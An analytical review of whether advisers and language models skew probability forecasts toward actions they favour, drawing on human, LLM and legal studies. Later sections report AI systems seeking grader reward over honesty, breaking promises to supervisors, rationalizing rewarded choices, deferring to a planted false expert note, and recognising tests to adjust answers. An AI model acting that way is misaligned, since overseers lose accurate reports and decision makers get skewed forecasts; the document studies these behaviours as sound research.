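If advocacy bias comes partly from a lopsided search for arguments, an adviser might correct it by looking for arguments against its own position. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested this with the Texas lawsuit and 98 business students. After reading the case, half the students had to list the weaknesses in their own side's position. The average gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses was $4,676 among pairs who listed weaknesses and $21,783 among pairs who did not. Of the pairs who listed weaknesses, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the other pairs.

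However, besides asking for weaknesses, the instructions told plaintiffs that the judge often awards less than they expect, and told defendants that the judge often awards more. A student could have narrowed the gap by adjusting their estimate to follow this hint, without thinking any harder about the case. The size of the improvement is also uncertain because there were only 49 pairs.

Warning people about the bias does not reduce it. Babcock and colleagues report that when they told participants about it in earlier work, the participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. The debating community evidently knows about the effect too, but debaters still show it. In the debating study, adjudicators, who were mostly experienced debaters, predicted a gap on facts of 10.5 points at the online tournaments, where the actual gap was 7.8.

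More elaborate methods have done worse than the simple list. Richards Heuer designed the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses for intelligence analysts, who have used it to avoid settling on a favourite explanation. The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis across the top of a table and every piece of evidence down the side, then marks how well each piece fits each hypothesis. After discarding evidence that fits all of them, the analyst chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour.

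For the valley, the columns might be "the river will top the embankment", "it will stop short" and "the upstream dam will hold the water back". Heavy rain is consistent with the first two, so it does little to show which of them is right. The procedure should reveal whether an adviser has been counting heavy rain as proof.

Otzipka and Volbert had half their participants use the method, and it made no significant difference to how they weighed the evidence or rated the child's statement. The comparison was demanding because the other half followed German standards that already require experts to consider alternative hypotheses. But other studies of the method have had mixed results, and some found confirmation bias in the scores in the table. Somebody has to decide whether a gauge reading is "consistent" with a flood, and a person who wants an evacuation can skew that decision as easily as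 the final number.

### Forecasters who have nothing to recommend

If advisers can't reliably correct themselves, an institution can assign the forecast to people who have no stake in it. Frankel found one success in Chile, where panels of independent experts estimate long-run growth and the long-run price of copper, the country's main export. Chile's official forecasts were not overoptimistic, even in booms. One country is weak evidence, though, and a government willing to give up control of its forecasts may already have been unusually prudent.

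In 2010, Britain moved its official economic and budget forecasts from the Treasury to a new Office for Budget Responsibility. By law, the office must take the government's stated policies into account and may not consider what alternative policies would do. This is stricter than Kent's rule, which let analysts compare courses of action if an official asked. In the valley, such an office could forecast the flood under the mayor's chosen plan but could not say how much safer sandbags would be.

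The Office for Budget Responsibility has still made large errors in one direction. For most of its existence it expected productivity growth to recover more than it did, and in November 2025 it cut its medium-term forecast by 0.3 percentage points, to 1% a year. Its earlier optimism made the public finances look healthier, as a Treasury forecast influenced by wishful thinking might have done. But the office had no policy to defend, and many other forecasters expected the same recovery because productivity had grown faster before the financial crisis. It looks like an ordinary forecasting mistake, which separating forecasting from policymaking isn't meant to prevent.

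The rule about stated policies has also distorted forecasts. For more than a decade, governments kept rises in fuel duty in their stated plans and then cancelled them, so the office had to count revenue that hardly anyone expected. Similarly, if a mayor promised every year to lay sandbags and never did, a law like this would make the hydrologist report a flood risk of 3% instead of 8%. The politician's preference gets into the forecast through the assumptions, even though the forecaster has no preference. A second forecast, based on what the forecaster thinks the government will do, would show readers the difference.

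It is hard to say whether the office has reduced bias overall, because its forecasts and the Treasury's before 2010 cover periods with very different shocks. The office's period includes the vote to leave the EU, the pandemic and a jump in energy prices.

Intelligence analysis provides better evidence of how accurate forecasters without a policy role can be. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what happened. The analysts were good at telling events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and their probabilities were well calibrated. Their main fault was underconfidence, as their probabilities tended to be too close to 50%.

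The underconfidence was greater for forecasts that mattered more to policy. Kent worried that analysts would exaggerate to make busy officials act, but these analysts erred towards caution. Mandel and Barnes removed much of that error with a formula that moved the probabilities away from 50%.

If these analysts had often skewed their forecasts by large amounts, they would have had trouble distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. But these figures wouldn't reveal small skews, especially if some analysts leaned one way and some the other. The study also has no comparison group, and Canadian analysts who also recommended policies might have forecast just as well.

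### The comparison nobody has made

No study here compares forecasters from the same group when only some of them are allowed to recommend an action. The experiments with random assignment assign everyone a side to argue. The studies of institutions compare different people, who face different questions and have different reasons to care about the answer. There is fairly strong evidence that an assigned side can bend an estimate, and that pay can too. Whether permission to recommend has the same effect on an adviser who picks her own side is still a guess.

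The existing results conflict on whether forbidding recommendations would make forecasts more or less accurate. The findings on debaters suggest that an adviser who has to prepare a case for evacuation will raise her own estimate of the flood risk, so forbidding recommendations should help. The findings on the Federal Reserve's non-voters suggest that people with less say over a decision put more of their preferences into the forecast, so forbidding recommendations might hurt. Both effects could occur, either in different people or in the same person at different times.

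To test directly whether recommending an action changes people's forecasts, researchers could give several hundred hydrologists the same river data and the same pay, and randomly choose some who must also advise the town. They would first ask all the hydrologists how cautious a town should be in general, then check whether the forecasts of the cautious and the relaxed differ more among those who must advise. Comparing only the two groups' average forecasts could miss an effect, because advisers who favour evacuation would raise their forecasts and those who oppose it would lower theirs, which might leave the average unchanged.

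The experiment would also need to be large. People on opposite sides in the debating study differed by a quarter of a standard deviation, so an adviser with a side and one without should differ by about half as much. An experimenter would need about 900 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small with one forecast from each person. Few countries could recruit 1,800 hydrologists, though asking each of them about many rivers would reduce the number needed. With a language model, the same experiment needs only two sets of instructions and as many fresh copies of the model as the budget allows.

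## Do language models bend their probabilities toward what they favour?

Language models lean toward some actions even when nobody has told them how to weigh the errors. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked several models how likely each patient was to need emergency care and, in a separate query, whether to send the patient to an emergency department. They used the two answers to work out how many unnecessary referrals each model treated as being as bad as one missed emergency. The number varied widely between models and changed with how much reasoning a model did. The models were all good at ranking patients by risk, so the differences in their advice came mostly from how they weighed the two errors.

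So models favour actions in the sense that matters for the valley. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability separately, so their experiment doesn't show whether a model that must give both answers would adjust the probability to fit its advice.

### Three ways it could happen

Models first learn to write by predicting human text, in which people who call for an evacuation usually also say the flood risk is high. Some of them call for an evacuation because they already think the risk is high, while others convince themselves that it is high by arguing for an evacuation, as the debaters did. A model that imitates them would give a higher flood probability once it had begun arguing for an evacuation than a fresh copy that had argued for nothing, even if a coin toss had decided the model's side.

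Developers then train the model further on ratings from people or automated graders. If the raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to give the forecast its reader hopes for. A mayor who mentions that she has already booked buses would get a higher forecast than one who complains about the price of buses. This bias should grow with training, and it could push the same model's forecasts up for one town and down for another.

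The model might also use its forecast to pursue a goal, such as keeping people out of danger above all else. It would then behave like the lying adviser at the start, who reports 12% because the town evacuates above 10%. The model would have no reason to lie if its forecast could not affect the decision.

For a model that would otherwise say 8%, the three explanations predict different results:

| Change to the request | Imitation | Reward for pleasing | A goal of its own |
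|---|---|---|---|
| The model must argue for evacuating | Forecast rises | Rises if the reader seems to want that | No change |
| The mayor hints that she wants to evacuate | Little change | Rises | No change |
| The forecast cannot affect the decision | Bias remains | Bias remains | Bias disappears |

The choice between the three positions depends partly on why models bend their probabilities. If they do it by imitating how people argue, forbidding recommendations should help, because the model never starts arguing. A ban would help little if the model is responding to a mayor's hints, and not at all if it can guess what the town will do with its number.

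### A paired test

To look for the bias, researchers could assemble one file of evidence about a river and give it to fresh copies of the same model, each with a different request:

- give a probability and nothing else
- give a probability, then recommend an action
- recommend an action, then give a probability
- argue for evacuating, or for staying, then give a probability

Next they would change the payoffs. Suppose the model estimates 8% when it gives only a probability. If evacuating costs 0.5 million, the town's threshold is 5% and it should evacuate. If evacuating costs 2 million, the threshold is 20% and the town should stay. The river is the same in both cases, so the forecast should be the same. If the model gives 10% when evacuating is cheap and 7% when it is expensive, the action is influencing the estimate.

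For each question, the researchers subtract the forecast given with expensive buses from the one given with cheap buses. Sorting the forecasts by the model's recommendation instead would make chance variation look like bias, because a copy of the model that gives a high forecast by luck will recommend evacuating on the basis of that forecast.

Suppose the average shift over 200 questions is 3 points, with a standard deviation of 12. The standard error is

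$$\frac{12}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.85,$$

which gives a 95% range of about 1.3 to 4.7 points. If the payoffs had no effect, luck would produce a shift this large about once in 2,000 tries. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of 2.4 points. Detecting a shift of one point would take about 1,100 questions.

Asking a model the same question many times is a poor substitute for asking it more questions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about each case, then drew several probabilities from each piece. The piece of reasoning a model started from explained about half the variation in its answers. At that rate, ten probabilities drawn from one piece of reasoning give less information than two drawn from separate pieces.

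The payoffs could also change a model's forecast even if it favours no action. The model might take a town's spending on buses as a sign of danger, or shift its estimate toward a number it has just read. Another group of copies should see the payoffs but give only a probability. Comparing these copies with those that must also recommend an action isolates the effect of recommending, which is what the dispute over advisers is about. To distinguish between favouring an action, reading danger into the spending, and shifting toward a recent number, the researchers could add a hint from the mayor to some requests and say in others that nobody will open the forecast until after the decision.

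#### Checking against what happened

The paired test detects a shift but doesn't show which forecast was better. Perhaps the model does more reasoning when it has to recommend something, and 10% is closer to the truth than 8%. To find out, researchers need questions whose outcomes are now known.

Researchers can test this by assigning the payoffs at random and collecting every case in which the model gave a 12% chance of flooding. The model will have recommended evacuating when buses were cheap and staying when they were expensive. If its recommendations don't affect its forecasts, floods should be equally common in both groups. If floods follow 8% of the forecasts that came with advice to evacuate and 12% of the others, the model has been inflating its probabilities to support evacuation. This test is slow because each group needs about 880 resolved forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting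 that gap.

Random assignment is essential for distinguishing bias from random error. With a fixed threshold of 10%, a model with unbiased random errors recommends evacuating more often when it overestimates the risk. Its forecasts will then look too high where it recommended evacuating and too low where it recommended staying, as they would if it were biased.

### What happens when a model has to decide

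Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, came closest to running the paired test. They wrote 200 cases from 20 public datasets. One case describes a student with poor results who may drop out. They asked each model five times for a probability based on the evidence alone and averaged the answers. They then gave a fresh copy of the model the same evidence and the penalty for each error, and asked it for a probability and a choice of action. In the student's case, the penalty was 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for a missed dropout.

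The researchers tested six small models from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. Before any extra training, the models' probabilities moved by 10 to 27 points more than repeated sampling would explain. Even a 10-point shift would make an 8% forecast useless to the town.

But Yamin and colleagues measured only how far the probabilities moved, without recording the direction. A model whose probabilities move in either direction when payoffs appear scores as badly as one that always moves them toward its preferred action. The researchers also introduced the payoffs and the request for a decision together, so either could have caused the movement.

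Another of their results makes motivated forecasts a less likely explanation. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their actions contradicted the probability in the same answer. Choosing at random would produce a contradiction about half the time. A motivated forecast should support the action, and these forecasts often didn't, so the payoffs seem to have confused the models more than biased them.

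Stronger models are much more consistent. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 16 requests about each of 1,500 cases, 500 each from screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three requests asked the model to judge a probability, and 13 asked it to make a decision. The researchers inferred a single degree of belief for each case from a model's answers to one kind of request, then used it to predict the model's answers to the other kind. For highly capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time.

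They also worded the same decision as a probability threshold, as the penalties for two errors, or as a bet. Weaker models acted at different probabilities depending on the wording, and often required a higher probability before placing a bet. The strongest model showed little of this inconsistency and acted close to the threshold it was given. If it had been inflating the probabilities behind an action it favoured, it should have acted too readily. But each request called for a single answer, so no model had to give the town a probability alongside its advice.

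A model's actions can also reveal information that its forecast leaves out. If a hydrologist regularly gives two valleys the same 8% chance of flooding but evacuates only the one that later floods, she knows more than her forecasts include. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in medical diagnosis by asking models for probabilities and actions in separate conversations, so that neither could influence the other. The models' actions contained information about the diagnosis that their stated probabilities lacked, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. Shading probabilities toward what the model favours would produce this pattern, but so would rounding them to the nearest 5%.

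#### Deciding before the forecast

A model asked for a probability before a recommendation may still settle on the action first. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) traces when models commit to an action as they reason. In 37% of decisions, the model committed before its reasoning first mentioned an action as a possible decision. Before the commitment, 68% of sentences were about reading the situation, compared with 29% afterwards.

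A model may look less at the evidence after deciding because it has less left to work out, so this pattern isn't necessarily bias. But it means that a model asked for "a probability, then a recommendation" may already have chosen the recommendation when it writes 8%. The separate-steps position requires recording the forecast before the mayor asks for advice, which would be safer if the forecast came from a copy of the model that doesn't know the request is coming.

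### Models that have argued for a side

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) assigned ten models to sides in 60 policy debates. After each of three speeches, each model privately rated its chance of winning. Since one side must lose, the two ratings should average 50%. They averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones, even though each side had by then read the other's earlier arguments.

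Some of this could have come from models believing they were better than their opponents, so Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate identical copies of themselves. The models' average confidence that they would win still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when the researchers told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the ratings rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

This is the best evidence that arguing a case can raise a model's estimate, and it is what we would expect if models imitate people. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, giving themselves a 65% chance of winning on average. But the models were forecasting their own success, which people and models may overrate for reasons unrelated to the topic. The models gave no rating before their first speech, and nobody asked them about facts that would have helped their side. A debater who overestimates their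 chance of persuading the judges may still give an honest figure for the river.

The models were also from 2024 and 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current ones. Prasad and Nguyen spent only $13, so cost is no obstacle. A better version would ask each model to estimate the chance of a flood before and after it argued, and have a neutral copy of the model read the same speeches. If the neutral copy's estimate rose as much as the debater's, that would mean the speeches contained good arguments.

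### Do models overrate good outcomes?

A model might favour an outcome without recommending any action. Cho and Koshiyama (2026) tested for this in *OptimismBench*, using 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam. They asked 16 models for the probability that the student passes and, separately, the probability that the student does not. They added the two answers, subtracted 100, and called a positive result optimism. Fourteen models scored between +4.2 and +16.6. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored −5.1 and −7.7.

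This score can't measure optimism, because it treats the good and bad outcomes alike. It is positive whenever the model's probabilities for the two add up to more than 100%. A model that gives 60% for passing and 50% for failing scores +10, and it would score the same if the two numbers were swapped. A model that adds 20 points to every chance of success and takes 20 from every chance of failure scores zero, though it is very optimistic. In one of the paper's own examples, a model gives 72% for passing and 20% for failing, which counts as pessimistic under the formula.

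The paper also reports average answers for six of the models, from a smaller set of runs, which allow a better comparison. Averaging a model's estimate for the good outcome with 100 minus its estimate for the bad one gives a single probability for the good outcome. This ranges from about 46% for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to 51% for Gemini Flash 3, both of which the paper calls optimistic. Claude Haiku 4.5, which the paper also calls optimistic, gives a slightly lower probability than Sonnet, which it calls pessimistic. The scenarios are invented, so nobody can say which model is right, but the models all judged the same scenarios, and a five-point disagreement would matter to the town.

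Cho and Koshiyama claim that alignment training, the later training that makes a model helpful and safe, sets the direction of the bias. They compared 11 models before and after this training. The score fell in all five pairs from the Qwen family, by 6 to 16 points, and rose in all four pairs from Meta's Llama family, by 15 to 41 points. Two of the Llama models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time before this training, so those comparisons are less certain. The training evidently changes the probabilities models give to events by a lot. Whether it makes them favour good outcomes is still unknown, because the score doesn't measure that.

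Cho and Koshiyama also applied the formula to recommendations, using ten scenarios and seven models. Six of the models had negative scores, which mean only that they gave weak support to both acting and not acting, although the scores can look like a preference for caution.

In the same benchmark, when a scenario stated the odds, for example that a programme admits 25% of applicants, every model repeated them accurately. So a model instructed to start from the valley's 100-year flood record has less room to bend its forecast toward the outcome it favours than one that must judge the risk from a description of the weather.

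### Following a party, a reward or an expert

People reason toward the conclusions their group prefers. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do the same. They repeated four political studies, originally run on 8,558 people, with ten models. In one of the original studies, telling people that they would later have to justify their party affiliation made them more likely to agree with their party about an energy law. The models' opinions did not follow the human pattern closely in any of the four studies.

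This is slight evidence against imitation, because a model that copied human partisans by default should have shown some of their loyalty. But the human studies work by reminding people of their party, and these models had no party. Pate and colleagues note that earlier researchers found something like motivated reasoning when they gave models a political identity or a job. A model told to act as the valley's emergency manager may therefore bias its forecasts more than one that is only asked about the river.

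The experiment has other limits. The researchers asked how strongly the models supported each policy, not how likely anything was. The models also declined to answer so often that the researchers had to drop many comparisons, including every one for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

#### After training on a reward

Training can make a model favour one kind of choice. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) rewarded some copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, for recommending safe options and others for recommending risky ones. They trained further copies to prefer either immediate or delayed benefits. They then gave each copy written principles that required the opposite choice.

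As training went on, the copies followed the principles less and made more excuses. One was supposed to recommend whatever had the greatest long-term benefit, but chose the immediate option on the grounds that the user might not need the other one in a year. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how much their answers looked like motivated reasoning. One author also rated 50 examples by hand, and the model's ratings were within one point of the author's on a five-point scale for 46 of them.

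The bias appeared in both directions, in copies trained to be cautious and in copies trained to take risks. This is good evidence that the reward determined the conclusion and the model found reasons for it afterwards. But Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, used a model that is very weak by current standards, and never asked for a probability. A model trained to recommend evacuations might give the town an unbiased probability, such as 8%, and rationalize only the claim that 8% is high enough to evacuate.

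#### Deferring to a confident note

A model can also adopt someone else's conclusion without any special training. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied AI judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether another AI system had completed a task. The researchers added a false one-sentence note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict from the judge. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts.

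In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the work because a note said the expert had found it incomplete. In between 67% and 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models, the judge similarly investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. These two models reversed themselves more often in the runs where they had done more checking. Even an offhand remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

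It is reasonable for a judge to give an expert's opinion some weight, since a judge that ignored every note would miss real errors. Giving that opinion more weight than evidence the judge has just checked is much harder to defend. Brown and colleagues found that telling the judges something was true influenced them much more than instructing them to check for it. In the valley, a request that begins "our engineer has already confirmed that we need to evacuate" could change the forecast even if the model has read the gauges itself. The town should therefore keep its engineer's conclusion out of the forecaster's instructions, though it can include her measurements.

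### Models that follow the grader

This deference might come from training that rewards pleasing whoever gives the score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents stated that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's stated the reverse.

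Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that acts on its developer's wishes should follow the leadership's preference, whatever it is, while one that acts to get reward should follow the grader's.

The researchers ran the test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. Later versions were also more likely to choose the option the grader rewards on harmless matters of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use.

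These models were not the version of o3 that OpenAI released, and the researchers measured actions, not probabilities. Following the grader also does not always make forecasts worse. A model that predicts its grader will score accuracy has an incentive to report 8%. The danger arises when a grader rates the whole answer and gives higher scores to forecasts that make the advice sound well founded, because a model like this would learn to produce them.

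The same method could test for motivated forecasts. One copy of the model would learn from training documents that graders prefer high risk estimates and users prefer low ones, and the other would learn the reverse. Both would then forecast flood risk for the same river. The documents would need careful wording, since a model trained on thousands of pages about graders who like high estimates may infer that floods are common.

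### How the results fit together

The studies seem to disagree largely because they varied different things. Small models' probabilities shift a lot when a prompt includes both payoffs and a request for a decision, while the strongest models act as if their beliefs stay much the same whatever the payoffs. Cues about what someone else wants or has concluded can change the behaviour of capable models too. Cues about party loyalty had little effect, probably because the models had no party. A strong model asked a neutral question about a river will therefore probably not change its forecast much just because the request mentions the price of buses. The bigger worry is that it will change its forecast when a mayor makes her hopes clear.

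Of the three explanations, reward for pleasing has the most support, from Højmark and colleagues and from Howe and Carroll. The debates give some support to imitation. None of these studies provides evidence that models skew their forecasts to pursue their own goals, but none tested for this, because none varied whether a forecast could affect the decision.

None of these studies varies only whether the model must recommend an action, which is the comparison that matters most. A search found no other study that does. The evidence on people has the same gap.

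### Models that suspect a test

Even the right experiment could miss a bias. Some of the models that Højmark and colleagues studied identified the conflict between grader and user as a test and adjusted their answers. One wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that, and another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap. A model that treats a question as a check for bias might likewise report 8% under every set of payoffs, then skew its forecasts for real towns. Finding no shift would therefore be weaker evidence than finding one.

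Giving each version of the question to a fresh copy of the model makes the test harder to recognise, because no copy sees the other versions. But a tidy file of gauge readings followed by a table of payoffs still looks like an experiment. Partly for this reason, Højmark and colleagues put the grader's preferences in training documents instead of the request. Only someone who can retrain the model can use this method.

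A town or a company that sells forecasts has a simpler option. It can take real requests for both a forecast and advice, make a second version of each that leaves out the request for advice, and send both versions to fresh instances of the model. Both versions would contain the same evidence, and because it would be as untidy as usual, the model would be less likely to identify the request as a test.

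## What decision makers do with a probability and with a recommendation

A biased forecast does harm only by influencing what the decision maker does. A mayor told that the risk is 12% can ask how the adviser got that number and may decide not to evacuate, while a mayor told to evacuate may do so without question. If people question probabilities more than instructions, withholding recommendations would protect their judgment even when the forecasts are biased.

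### The same advice in two wordings

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested this on 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose for each whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers also randomly varied whether a summary described the man as Black or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

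One group got no advice. The other four got advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. One version suggested calling the police much more often for Black and Muslim men. The researchers had instilled this bias with only 2,000 short example sentences. The other version treated all the men alike. Some participants saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw only that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence. The flag appeared whenever the model would have recommended calling the police, so both wordings carried the same information.

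Without advice, participants were no more likely to call the police on Black or Muslim men. With biased recommendations, the odds that a participant called the police were about 1.5 times as high for a Black man as for a white one, among both clinicians and non-experts. For Muslim men, the odds were 1.5 times as high among clinicians and 1.7 times as high among non-experts. Biased flags produced no significant disparity. Judging by the published margins of error, the advantage of flags over recommendations is fairly secure for religion but could be due to chance for race.

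The difference is clearer in how far people followed the advice at all. This table shows how much a suggestion to call the police multiplied the odds that a participant did so, with 1 meaning no influence:

| | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

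A clinician who would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases would call them in about 55% after a biased recommendation and about 27% after a biased flag.

Flags protected the non-experts mainly because the non-experts ignored them, including those from the unbiased model. Clinicians may have done better, since they gave some weight to the unbiased model's flags and none to the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians stopped finding the biased model reasonable because it flagged so many calls. If so, the clinicians were exercising judgment, though the gap between their two figures is barely large enough to take seriously.

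The experiment only roughly compares a probability, such as "8%", with a recommendation, such as "evacuate", because its forecast was a yes-or-no flag. Whoever sets a flag's threshold has already decided how much risk is worth mentioning. The participants also knew the emergencies weren't real. GPT-2 offered no reasons, while a current model can give a page of persuasive reasons for a probability, which might make the probability much harder to ignore.

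### Risk scores in American courts

Judges in the United States have worked with both probabilities and recommendations for years. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person until trial and on what conditions. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that over 60% of Americans live in places that use risk assessment tools for these decisions.

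One of these tools, the Public Safety Assessment, gives the judge two six-point scores, one for the risk that the person will miss a court date and one for the risk of a new crime. It also gives a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A separate framework combines these scores with other considerations into a recommendation, which the judge can accept, change or ignore. The framework contains the value judgments, so two counties with different frameworks could give judges opposite advice based on the same scores, as the two hydrologists did.

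*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where case numbers determined, in effect at random, whether the judge received an algorithm's risk assessment of the defendant. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The assessment had little overall effect on the judges' decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reanalysed the trial and found that the assessment did not make cash bail decisions more accurate. Following its recommendations automatically would generally have led to worse decisions than the judges made, with or without the assessment.

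This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that judges will do whatever software recommends. But the trial can't show whether its small effect came from the scores or the recommendation, because judges received both or neither. Separating the two would take a third group of cases, in which judges saw only the scores. The result may also depend on how readily the judges respond to the tool. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who differ in this way, because such differences can change the effect that a trial measures.

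Utah would be a good place to run the three-way version. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on a related trial in four Utah counties, where judges made the initial release decision by reading files online, without a hearing. The researchers could therefore see everything the judge saw, and a defendant's manner in court could not affect the decision.

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment and made release without cash bail the default for people at low or moderate risk. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the law changed how judges set bail but raised releases only slightly, and that the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. The economist Alex Albright compared Kentucky cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations made judges more lenient in borderline cases, beyond any effect of the risk prediction itself.

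Albright's explanation is that a recommendation helps protect a judge from blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge can point out that the official advice was to release. Similarly, a mayor who keeps everyone at home after hearing only "8%" takes the blame alone if the river floods, but can share it if the advice was to stay. A recommendation can therefore change a decision by weakening the accountability that Nixon wanted to keep for himself, even if it provides no new information.

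Albright's earlier work on Kentucky complicates the case for protecting decision makers' judgment. Judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants at similar risk. Participants in the hotline experiment judged fairly until they received biased advice, but in Kentucky some of the unfairness came from the judges' freedom to ignore the advice. Liu and colleagues also warn that the effects of risk tools are hard to isolate because places often adopt them alongside other reforms, as Kentucky did.

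### When the score is the decision

A probability given without a recommendation can leave a decision maker as little room for judgment as an order. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about the data behind the refusal. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It described its role as a forecast-only adviser would, saying that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

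Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application if the score was too low.

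The CJEU also worried that the law would leave a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to give the applicant an explanation, because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Under the ruling, an agency may produce scores used in this way only if a contract makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

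On this view, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how the recipient uses it. A 92% chance of repayment amounts to a decision at a bank that refuses everyone below 95%, but it is only information to a loan officer who weighs it against other evidence. Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about them, so it wouldn't cover a flood forecast for a whole valley, but the same reasoning applies to a town that always evacuates when the chance of a flood is above 10%.

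Courts and legislatures have since worked on the ruling's consequences. In February 2025 the court held in another case that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and must take any claim of trade secrecy to a regulator or court (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent four disputes over SCHUFA's disclosures back for rehearing (ntv, 2026, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*). The outcome depends on whether the company that received the score relied on it decisively (Nicolas, 2026, *SCHUFA-Urteil*), which is hard for a rejected applicant to know. SCHUFA need not disclose more for now, but the court strengthened consumers' position on proof (Hesse, 2026, *SCHUFA vor Gericht*).

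Germany has also written a law specifically for scoring. The text, in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), allows companies to produce and use such scores under conditions. They may not use a person's age, sex, name, address, social media data or bank transactions. On request, they must disclose which data they used, how heavily the most influential criteria counted and how informative the score is to a lender. People can contest a decision based on a score and have a human make it instead. The Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) records that parliament passed the law on 17 April 2026 and that it takes effect on 20 November.

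Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed amending it, but *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, found that a draft from the member states appeared to drop the amendment. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Britain, by contrast, has generally permitted significant automated decisions with safeguards since February 2026.

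### A forecast for next year and a forecast for tonight

The US Food and Drug Administration decides which software for clinicians to regulate as a medical device partly by how much time the clinician using it has. Under its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, software can avoid regulation if, among other conditions, it offers options without directing the clinician to one of them and lets the clinician check the basis for its advice. Software that provides a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat can qualify.

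Software that gives a single recommendation isn't strictly exempt from the FDA's device rules, but the agency doesn't intend to enforce them where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions for exemption. National Law Review points out that the FDA hasn't explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

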